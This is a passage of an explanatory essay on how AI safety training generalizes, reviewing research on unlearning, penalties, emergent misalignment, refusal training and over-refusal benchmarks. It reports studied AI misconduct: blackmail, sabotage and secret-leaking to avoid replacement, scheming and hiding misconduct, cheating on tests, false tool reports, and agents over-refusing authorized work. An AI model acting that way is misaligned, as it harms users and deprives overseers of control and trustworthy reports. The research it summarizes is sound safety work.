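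The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B-chat with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They taught the model about all 200, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They succeeded if a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never learned about those authors. At 5%, only versions of Negative Preference Optimization succeeded. At 10%, only the version with a retain loss succeeded while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

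The retain loss is ordinary training on the texts the model should remember, so the strongest version relies on good examples as well as a reference model. Raising the retain loss's weight from 0 to 2 improved the forgetting itself, perhaps because it preserved the form of an answer while the penalty removed the facts. The researchers raised the weight to 5 to make the model forget 50% of the authors, and to 12 for 90%.

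The main problem with applying this evidence to unseen harms is that unlearning succeeds when the penalty does not spread beyond its targets. At the 10% level, the model has to forget 20 authors and remember the other 180. The penalty also shifted probability from the forgotten answers to fluent sentences with wrong details. That is acceptable for unlearning, but it would be a problem if a developer penalized only particular false statements and the assistant replaced them with other false ones.

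### Adding the model's own replies

The third method addresses harmful replies directly. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, noticed that the "preferred" replies in public safety datasets are often harmful themselves, only less so than the rejected ones. They proposed Distributional Dispreference Optimization, which uses only the rejected replies from the human-labeled data. In place of the preferred reply, it uses $K$ replies, $y_1$ to $y_K$, that the model writes itself. Let $\rho(y)$ be the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which measures how much likelier a reply is than under a reference model, and let $\bar\rho$ be the average of $\rho$ over the self-written replies. The objective is then

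$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\bar\rho-\alpha\,\rho(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_l$ is the harmful reply, $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Training makes the model's own replies more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The main experiment trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts, with 11 of the model's own replies to each. In the table, one reward model scored harmfulness, another scored helpfulness, and GPT-4 judged whether each tested model's replies were better than Alpaca's.

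| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness | Judged better than Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO, full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| Distributional Dispreference Optimization | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| Same, without self-written replies | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
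| Same, self-written replies without instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

Without the self-written replies, the objective has the same form as Negative Preference Optimization. It reduced harmfulness about as much as DPO did with one preferred reply per prompt, so the preferred replies in this dataset seem to have added little. This result is good evidence for Cheng's claim, at least when the examples of good behavior are low quality.

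The rest of the improvement depended on the instructions the researchers used to prompt the model for its self-written replies. These instructions, some of them moral, were meant to make the replies more varied and less harmful. Without them, nearly all of the improvement disappeared, and the model was more harmful than with no self-written replies at all. So the full method does use good examples, although a model wrote them and no person labeled them. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the results provide little evidence about unseen harms.

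### From one kind of misconduct to another

Suppressing a behavior in one area can suppress it elsewhere. In the 2025 study *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, researchers used unlearning to stop models from refusing requests about one topic, either cybersecurity or safety, and then measured refusals in seven domains. Refusals sometimes also fell in unrelated domains, such as bias. Topics with similar representations in the model's earlier layers were more susceptible, and training on a small amount of data from the affected domains largely restored the refusals. Refusal is a behavior developers want to keep, but training against one kind of misconduct might likewise reduce related kinds.

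Training against one kind of misconduct has sometimes had a much narrower effect. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. Training on very similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misconduct in those tests but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

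Most of those experiments trained models to imitate good responses, so they don't measure the effect of penalties directly. But the researchers report similar effects from using the same dilemmas in reinforcement learning. This kind of training has another drawback, which is that it removes a warning sign of misconduct while leaving much of the misconduct in place.

A broader experiment by the same team gave a more hopeful result. They used reinforcement learning on conversations in which users made harmful requests or tried to get around the model's safeguards. This reduced misconduct in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, where the model itself had to act. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training conversations sped up the improvement, even though the tools were never useful for the task. The model seems to have generalized from refusing users' harmful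 requests to not causing harm on its own initiative. But the training covered many topics, and reinforcement learning can reward good replies as well as penalize bad ones, so the improvement can't be attributed to penalties alone.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports a related pattern in its o3-mini models. Deception about tools became more common in a model that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning, and less common in a baseline model. The false playlist report involved the same kind of deception, so the decline in the baseline model is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties.

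### When a new reward favors harm

Safety training may also affect how a model responds when later training rewards new misconduct. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens tested this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (April 2026), using 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model to satisfy simulated users in three settings: a therapy chatbot, a general advice chatbot and political questions. Half of the users preferred replies that were bad for them. In the advice setting, one trained model encouraged an aspiring fashion model to start smoking to stay thin.

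Larger models exploited such users less in the therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). Telling the advice chatbot that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation in that setting.

To separate the effect of size from that of earlier training, the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two seven-billion-parameter base models, which had only been pretrained. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. The researchers conclude that safety training limits which replies a model produces, so harmful ones rarely appear and rarely get rewarded. But base models also lack the other training chat models receive, such as training to follow instructions, which could explain some of the difference.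 Safety training also commonly combines good and bad examples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of penalties.

This protection is hard to measure in advance. A four-billion-parameter model showed no selective exploitation at the start of the therapy training and little during the first half, but ended up more exploitative than the two smallest models. Most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers checked did not predict which models would become exploitative.

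Anthropic had a similar problem with much more capable models in 2026, when Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that pre-release audits had not warned of misconduct this severe. The biased reasoning involved had become less common in successive models, which Anthropic tentatively attributed to updated training environments.

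### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to imitate bad examples of one kind can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then began to misbehave on questions unrelated to code, for instance by recommending that AI enslave humanity, which they call emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study (2026), the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

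Other models and bad examples give similar results. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the figure for the later GPT-4.1 at about 50%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Whether the bad behavior spreads depends on what the examples imply about whoever wrote them. In the earlier paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley's team gave the insecure code a harmless purpose, such as a class on computer security, and the bad behavior did not spread. Nothing about writing insecure code when a teacher asks for it implies hostility in other situations. But if the examples show security holes being slipped into a user's program without telling the user, a general disposition to harm users explains them as well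 as a narrow habit does.

Some evidence suggests that the general disposition is also easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who found that a broadly misaligned solution was more efficient and stable than one confined to the training topic. The survey describes an experiment in which a single direction in a model's internal activations accounted for most of the misalignment. Adding that direction to a well-behaved model caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model eliminated the misalignment.

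### Why penalties might not spread the same way

Penalizing a single example by gradient ascent is the exact opposite of imitating it, since it changes every score by the same amount in the other direction. This suggests that if imitating insecure code makes a model broadly worse, penalizing insecure code might make it broadly better, but it doesn't establish that.

GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before it was trained on such code. If it gave a certain insecure line a probability of $\pi=0.0001$, ordinary imitation training would push the line's score up with a strength of $1-\pi=0.9999$, and would keep pushing until the model wrote such lines regularly. Negative Sample Reinforcement would push the score down with a strength of only $\pi(1-\pi)$, or about 0.0001. A penalty therefore changes little in a model that already behaves well on the penalized task, even if the model behaves badly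 on other tasks.

An imitation target specifies what the model should write, and the model can become more likely to write it by adopting a character who would. A penalty rules out one output but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. A model can avoid a penalty for insecure code by writing secure code, by refusing to write code, or by introducing a security hole that the checker misses. Of these, only writing secure code suggests a generally trustworthy assistant.

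Still, one internal change can improve many kinds of answers at once. In the Llama experiment, researchers took a direction associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the activations of the misaligned one. This cut the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. A broad correction is therefore at least partly possible, but the researchers supplied the direction themselves, and penalizing a narrow set of outputs might not produce the same change.

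None of these studies shows that penalizing one narrow kind of misconduct makes a model behave well in general. A direct test could start with a model that already misbehaves in many contexts, such as GPT-4o after its training on insecure code. Researchers would penalize only its insecure code, then repeat the questions unrelated to code. They would also have to check that its answers remained coherent and useful, because a model that produced only gibberish would also stop giving harmful answers.

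## Training on good examples, compared with training on bad ones

Unlike a penalty, a good example gives the learner something to do, but it doesn't show which of the alternatives would have been wrong.

Suppose a warehouse robot learns from five recordings of a worker carrying boxes between two doors. The worker always walks around a marked patch of floor. Crossing it may be forbidden, or the worker may just happen to go the other way. If both routes are equally long and the worker has no preference, the chance of all five trips going around the patch is about 3%. If the route across is much shorter, so that the worker would normally take it 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.03%. The recordings are much better evidence of a prohibition when the worker had a reason to break it. If no box ever had to go near the patch, the recordings contain no evidence about whether crossing it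 is forbidden.

Even strong evidence that the worker avoids the patch doesn't show whether crossing it would ruin a pair of shoes or kill someone. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) proposes that industrial robots working close to people learn from the behavior of careful experts, because it is difficult to define or simulate every catastrophe. An expert's level of care can indicate how serious a hazard is. A worker who walks quickly past a puddle but slows down near a forklift is probably more worried about the forklift. But a robot can learn this only about hazards that the expert encountered while being recorded.

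### Errors that compound

An imitator's own mistakes can also take it into situations that no demonstration covers. Standard learning theory assumes that training and test cases come from the same source, but an imitator's actions affect which cases it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can therefore compound. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step, the total over $T$ steps can be of order $\epsilon T^2$ rather than $\epsilon T$.

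Suppose an imitator errs on one step in 1,000 while it follows the demonstrated path, but any error takes it off the path, and it then gets every later step wrong. In a task of 100 steps it would make about 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't take it off the path. In a task of 200 steps it would make about 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes.

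Ross and Bagnell propose training over several rounds of interaction, so that the learner practices in the situations its own actions lead to. An AI assistant may need something similar. If every tool call in its demonstrations succeeds and the demonstrated assistant never makes a mistake, the model never sees how to respond to an error or admit a mistake. After falsely reporting that a playlist is ready, for example, it may go on to describe the songs. Demonstrations of an assistant noticing and correcting a mistake might fix this, but additional flawless ones wouldn't.

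A model can imitate people better on average and still behave worse in rare emergencies. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) makes this point about cars that learn from human drivers. Suppose a hazard appears in one situation out of 10,000 and human drivers always steer around it, but a model gives a 50% probability to hitting it. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, the model's penalty is 0.69 in that situation, but this adds only 0.00007 to its average. A model that always avoids the hazard gets a worse overall score if its predictions of routine driving add just 0.0001 more to its average penalty, so a developer who compares the two models by how well they imitate people will choose the dangerous one.

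### Robots that learn from failures

Failed demonstrations might supply information that good ones leave out. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson tested this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), using a method that infers a reward from behavior and then looks for actions that earn it. Many rewards fit the same good demonstrations, so they used failed ones to narrow the choice.

They described a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as being at the target or next to a person. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning adjusts the weights until the learner encounters each feature about as often as the good demonstrations do. The new method adds a second weight for each feature $k$, based on the failures:

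$$w_k^F=\frac{\mu_k-\tilde\mu_k^F}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\tilde\mu_k^F$ is how often the failed runs encounter the feature, $\mu_k$ is how often the learner encounters it from the same starting points, and a smaller $\lambda$ gives the failures more influence. Suppose the failed runs spend four steps next to a person on average, the learner spends one, and $\lambda$ is 2. The extra weight is −1.5, which pushes the learner further away from people. If the learner and the failed runs reach the target equally often, the extra weight on reaching it is zero, so the learner doesn't start avoiding the target just because some failed runs reached it too.

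In simulations, a robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. Training on failed runs as well as good ones always improved its performance on the task, even when the failed runs also headed for the target. But when the good runs showed the robot avoiding the obstacle, adding failed runs hardly changed how far it stayed from the failed behavior. Failed runs helped it stay further from that behavior only when the good runs showed how to reach the target and nothing about the obstacle.

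The researchers also used 47 runs in which an expert steered a real robot politely around a person. For safety, they produced 59 failed runs in a simulator, where they made the robot run into people or follow them. Adding the failures again improved performance on the task, but a learner trained only on good runs avoided the failed behavior just as well. These results suggest that bad examples improve safety most when the good ones leave out a hazard. They don't show how a learner handles kinds of harm it hasn't seen, because the tests involved the same kinds of failure as the training data.

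Failures can also be hard to interpret, because a failed run doesn't show which part of it was wrong. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes an earlier method by Grollman and Billard in which someone had to sort failed attempts into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it. The right action then lies between the two groups. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, avoid sorting by rewarding the learner for behaving unlike past failures. Their method performed about as well as existing ones, though a learner rewarded this way can still fail in new ways.

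### Same demonstrations, different lessons

Good examples can be just as ambiguous for language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on different documents, then on identical conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Since the conversations were identical, this difference came from the explanations in the documents.

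OpenAI had made a similar argument for teaching rules directly. Models usually have to work out a developer's rules from labeled examples, and OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some harmful replies and some over-refusal to this. OpenAI instead put the relevant rules in the prompt and had a model reason about them before answering, then trained on the reasoning and the answer with the rules removed from the prompt. It followed this with reinforcement learning, using a grader that had access to the rules. The resulting model, o1, resisted disguised harmful requests better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

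Li and colleagues used a version of this method as a baseline. In their safety test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The training demonstrations were ordinary conversations with one question and one answer. When the model read documents explaining a set of principles before training on the demonstrations, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training without the documents, on demonstrations that included reasoning about the principles, lowered misconduct to 48% and 14%, respectively.

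The documents added 41 million tokens of training data, so that comparison doesn't hold the amount of data fixed. However, Li and colleagues also increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, and adding the documents helped at every size. On Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with reasoning did nearly as well at the largest sizes. The principles dealt directly with self-preservation and using bad means for good ends, so the test put the model in a new situation but didn't involve an unseen harm.

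A further experiment did match the amount of data. The researchers wrote three sets of principles around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added many detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misconduct. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harm 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. More prohibitions helped, as we would expect from Cheng's argument, but explanations prevented more of this misreading.

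### Refusing bait, with and without reasons

Demonstrations in which someone turns down a tempting shortcut may not be the best kind, although the warehouse example suggests they are. Kutasov and colleagues trained on about 10,000 of them. In each, Claude had an unethical way to reach its goal, much like those in the blackmail and sabotage tests, and didn't take it. The training reduced misconduct in the tests only from 22% to 15%.

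The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about ethics and oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. Claude still refused to misbehave, but its responses now discussed why. With the best instructions, misconduct fell to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The instructions may have changed more than the reasons given, for example by making Claude more open about its doubts, but the two sets of demonstrations still had very different effects even though they showed the same choices.

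Another dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, looked much less like the tests but worked even better for its size. Three million tokens of it reduced misconduct to about 1%, the same as 85 million tokens of bait transcripts. The model trained on advice also did better than the others in a broader automated assessment of misconduct. This is some of the best evidence that good examples can reduce harms the training didn't target.

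The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behavior it intends for the model. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%.

Anthropic's team thinks Claude misbehaved in these tests because its safety training didn't cover such situations. In their view, it fell back on how AIs act in dramatic stories, a pattern learned in pretraining and partly from science fiction. To change this, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The team isn't sure which features of the stories matter.

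### Reading about good and bad AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of including such text from the start of training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the training text about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad one.

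| Pretraining data | Scenarios that the documents covered | Scenarios held out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and only the good ones changed answers to the held-out questions. Filtering out discussion of AI helped too, but less than adding the good documents. Adding them only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit.

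This comparison comes closest to matching the amounts of good and bad material, but it doesn't compare good examples with prohibitions. The bad documents described misconduct without labeling it unacceptable, so a model could learn from them that AIs behave that way. Surprisingly, after all the models went through the same safety training, the one that had read about badly behaved AI behaved better than the one that had read ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. If so, descriptions of misconduct could be useful as long as later training marks the misconduct as wrong.

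The model that had read about well-behaved AI still did best. After the same safety training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, it chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, choosing between two written options is much easier than noticing a problem during a task. The held-out questions also involved familiar dangers from the AI safety literature, such as deception and seeking power.

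Training a model to imitate misconduct can affect its behavior more broadly than reading about misconduct did here, as emergent misalignment shows. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training GPT-4o on correct answers in the same narrow areas did not make it misaligned.

### Rewarding good traits

Reinforcement learning can also reward general traits of good behavior. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI wrote conversations that each called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or caution about irreversible harm. In one, a user is about to publish a health claim based on a study the assistant cited earlier, but the user can't find the study. A good response retracts the claim and doesn't invent another source. Flawless demonstrations don't show how to recover from a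 mistake like this.

These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data, and a baseline model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The new model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the new model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

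To check that the improvement didn't come only from overlap between training and test topics, the researchers ran another experiment in which all the new conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. Another model, whose new conversations excluded health and science, improved on 9 of 10 health evaluations. The main model also became less deceptive about its use of tools, although the new conversations didn't train it on tool use. This is encouraging for cases like the false playlist report.

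Each conversation's grading criteria listed failures to avoid as well as things to do, so the training signal didn't come purely from good examples. The baseline model was trained on ordinary data rather than on an equal number of bad examples. The results therefore show that rewarding good traits generalizes, but not whether it generalizes better than penalizing bad ones.

### What models copy from good examples

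A model can also learn the wrong feature of a good example. Much safety training uses refusals of harmful requests as examples of what to do. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 harmful requests and trained models on three kinds of reply to them: a stock refusal alone, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", the reasons against the request alone, and both together. All the models also trained on the same 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column covers harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon.

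| Replies in training | Complied with plain harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) | Complied in tests with jailbreak-style requests | Refused harmless requests, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2% | 25% | 52% |
| Reasons only | 6% | 20% | 29% |
| Refusal and reasons | 2% | 21% | 61% |

Giving only reasons cut over-refusal by more than half compared with the standard mixture. It hardly changed compliance with jailbreak-style requests, but slightly raised compliance with plain harmful requests on this benchmark. When the reasons named the specific action and its danger, over-refusal fell further, to 20%.

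Over-refusal comes partly from repeated phrases in the training replies. When Kim and Kim began every reasons-only reply with "Thank you for asking!", over-refusal rose from 29% to 56%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. In another test, they added stock refusals only to replies about requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless requests containing it, such as where to shoot a good photo, fell from 88% to 72%. The model seems to have learned to associate the stock refusal with the word instead of the harm.

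OpenAI has also moved away from mainly teaching refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a change from refusal training in o3 to "safe-completion" training in GPT-5 Thinking. Safe-completion training focuses on whether the output is safe.

Safety filters can learn the same habit. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the training data for the WildGuard filter and found 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled harmless. Training on such data rewards a filter for treating apologetic wording as a sign of safety, and WildGuard was more sensitive to refusal wording than any other filter tested. A response that apologizes and then gives the dangerous instructions might get past it.

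When people's approval determines which examples count as good, a model may learn flattery. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) notes that several unrelated reasons can explain the same preference. Suppose raters choose the reply they prefer in each of 1,000 conversations. In 900 of them the user is right, and the raters choose the honest reply, which agrees with the user. In the other 100 the user is wrong, and the raters choose the flattering reply 60 times. A model that always agrees matches 960 of the raters' choices, while a model that is always honest matches 940. The training data slightly favors flattery, although most of the approved replies are honest.

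Anthropic had a related problem with its bait transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues got even worse results from selecting transcripts with a model trained to predict people's preferences than from selecting those in which Claude refused the bait. They think the preference model's scores were a poor measure of proper behavior in such situations.

### Examples from both sides of the limit

Even excellent demonstrations may be far from the limit. If an assistant sees helpful answers about garden fertilizer and refusals to explain bomb-making, it gets little guidance on the many chemistry questions in between. Examples just inside and just outside the limit show more precisely where it is. In the wording experiment, harmless requests in matching styles helped Qwen3Guard learn the limit more precisely.

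Some developers now build such contrasts into an assistant's training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an open model whose rewards come from a system trained on pairs of replies. In these pairs, a safe reply to a harmful request is preferred to an unsafe one, and a helpful reply to a harmless request is preferred to an unnecessary refusal. Over-refusal is therefore a bad example too, so a model can't get a high reward by refusing everything.

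Most of the experiments above don't measure that error. An assistant can cause harm as well as fail to recognize it, so the table below gives rates of misconduct or harmful compliance instead of recall. A dash means the comparison includes no separate figure.

| Study | What training varied | What was new in the test | Harm | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiarlis and colleagues | Good runs without or with failed runs | Starting positions | Failures helped avoidance only where good runs omitted the hazard | – |
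| Li and colleagues | Demonstrations with reasoning; documents plus demonstrations | An agent's situation instead of a chat | 48% and 5% (Qwen2.5); 14% and 7% (Qwen3) | – |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Refusals of bait without or with ethical reasoning | Details of similar scenarios | 15% and 3% | – |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice to users about dilemmas | The model faces the dilemma itself | About 1%, down from 22% | – |
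| Tice and colleagues | Documents about badly or well-behaved AI | Held-out scenarios | 40% and 6% | – |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Ordinary rewards alone or with rewards for good traits | Independent evaluations, some in other domains | Better on 44 of 53 | – |
| Kim and Kim | Refusals, reasons, or both | Jailbreak-style requests | 25%, 20% and 21% | 52%, 29% and 61% |

The missing figures matter because a model that refused anything unusual could do well in many of these tests. None of the experiments compares training on good examples with training on an equal number of penalized bad ones by testing for a kind of harm that appears in neither set. The evidence that demonstrations work better when they include reasons is therefore much stronger than the evidence that good examples work better than bad ones.

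*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that teaching o3 principles against deception reduced its covert misconduct from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the safety lab Apollo Research, which worked on the study with OpenAI, points out that a model that has learned to hide its misconduct looks the same in a test as one that has stopped. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* compares this to a person who is punished for cheating and learns only to cheat more carefully. Teaching a model reasons is meant to prevent this, but a lower score alone can't show that it worked. Apollo therefore wants tests that differ greatly from the training and that still work when a model may know it is being tested.

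Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many new requirements a test would need. They treat each requirement, such as stopping at stop signs, as having its own test cases and acceptable error rate. Suppose a developer wants to detect, with 95% confidence, any model that exceeds the acceptable error rate by more than 10 percentage points on more than 5% of requirements. By their theorem, the developer would draw 120 requirements at random and test the model on 35 fresh cases for each, or 4,200 cases. The developer would accept the model only if it passed on every requirement.

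By this standard, a benchmark with seven held-out harms is very small. The guarantee also covers only the collection of requirements the developer draws from, so it doesn't extend to harms nobody thought to include. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must train on before it will satisfy the others.

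## False alarms and drift in filters in use

As the example with Trust The Typical showed, a filter's false alarms can far outnumber the harmful requests it catches when harm is rare. The rarer the harm, the lower the false alarm rate has to be. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. It catches 95 harmful requests and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,094 flags are correct.

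In general, if a share $p$ of requests is harmful and the filter has recall $r$ and false alarm rate $a$, the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{rp}{rp+a(1-p)}.$$

For half of the flags to be right, the filter must raise as many false alarms as correct flags. With 95 correct flags and 999,900 harmless requests, that means a false alarm rate of about 0.0095%, or one in roughly 10,500 harmless requests. Better recall hardly helps. If a filter caught all 100 harmful requests but kept its 1% false alarm rate, still only 0.99% of its flags would be right. Researchers set most of the filters in the earlier experiments to flag 1% or 5% of harmless cases, which is about 100 to 500 times the rate needed here.

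Such a filter blocks about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. That may be acceptable if the harmful requests are for help with a nerve agent, but not if they are for rude limericks.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

An average over ordinary traffic can also hide a high false alarm rate on requests that merely sound dangerous. Over-refusal benchmarks collect such requests. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 safe prompts by hand, in ten categories. One category uses words with two meanings, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well just by answering everything. OR-Bench uses language models to produce 80,000 prompts. One model writes harmful requests and rewrites them as harmless ones that still sound suspicious, and other models remove any that are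 still harmful. Filters can struggle with both benchmarks, as Trust The Typical did.

Neither benchmark keeps the task fixed while changing only the risk. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) does this for protein design, with 47 sets of three prompts. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a target, which is a human protein in the first prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second and a bacterial toxin in the third. The researchers gave all the prompts to 19 models in May 2026. The share of outright refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

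A high refusal rate didn't mean good judgment. The researchers scored models with Youden's J, which is recall minus the false alarm rate, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the riskiest prompts, which suggests that it refused more of the harmless ones.

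Refusing the riskiest prompts isn't clearly right either. The benchmark assigns risk by checking official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, but a protein that binds to a toxin might be useful as a treatment. A high score therefore means a model's refusals follow those lists, which are only a rough guide to whether its answers would do harm.

Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% had the same stated reason. Weidener and colleagues think this suggests that the refusals came from a small set of standard refusals in the service through which people access the models, rather than from the models' reasoning about each case.

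### Authorized and unauthorized versions of one task

An agent uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and it may find out whether an action is acceptable only after it has started. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, September 2026) tests this with 1,000 sets of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow. In each set, one task is openly harmful, one hides the same harm behind a routine-looking request, one is plainly harmless, and one looks risky but is something the user is authorized to do. A set might involve deleting accounts, for example, and the agent might discover along the way whether they are the user's own test accounts or belong to customers.

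The table shows how often agents completed the authorized tasks that looked risky, and how often they avoided the harm in the unauthorized tasks that looked routine. The columns marked "with add-on" show the effect of a module the researchers trained later. A dash means they didn't test the module with that model.

| Model | Authorized tasks completed | With add-on | Disguised harm blocked | With add-on |
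|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 57.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | – | 99.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% | 58.9% | 91.2% | 95.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 68.4% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 60.7% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" | 90.2% | – | 66.4% | – |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 10.6% | 78.7% | 87.1% |

A model can fail a task because it lacks the skill or because it refuses, so a low completion rate doesn't prove over-refusal. The uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90% of the authorized tasks, so they can't have been too hard for a model of that size, and most of the standard version's failures were probably over-refusal. But the uncensored version also let through about a third of the disguised harm. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, blocked 79% of that harm but also failed almost every authorized task, so it may often have avoided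 harm only because it lacked the skill to carry it out.

Yang and colleagues trained their add-on module to redirect unsafe plans and undo needless refusals. The training data contained examples of both, along with sound reasoning to leave alone. Before each action, the module reads the agent's current reasoning and rewrites it where necessary, and the agent then chooses its action again. Across ten systems, completion of authorized tasks rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and blocking of disguised harm rose by 5.4. Seven of the ten improved on both measures.

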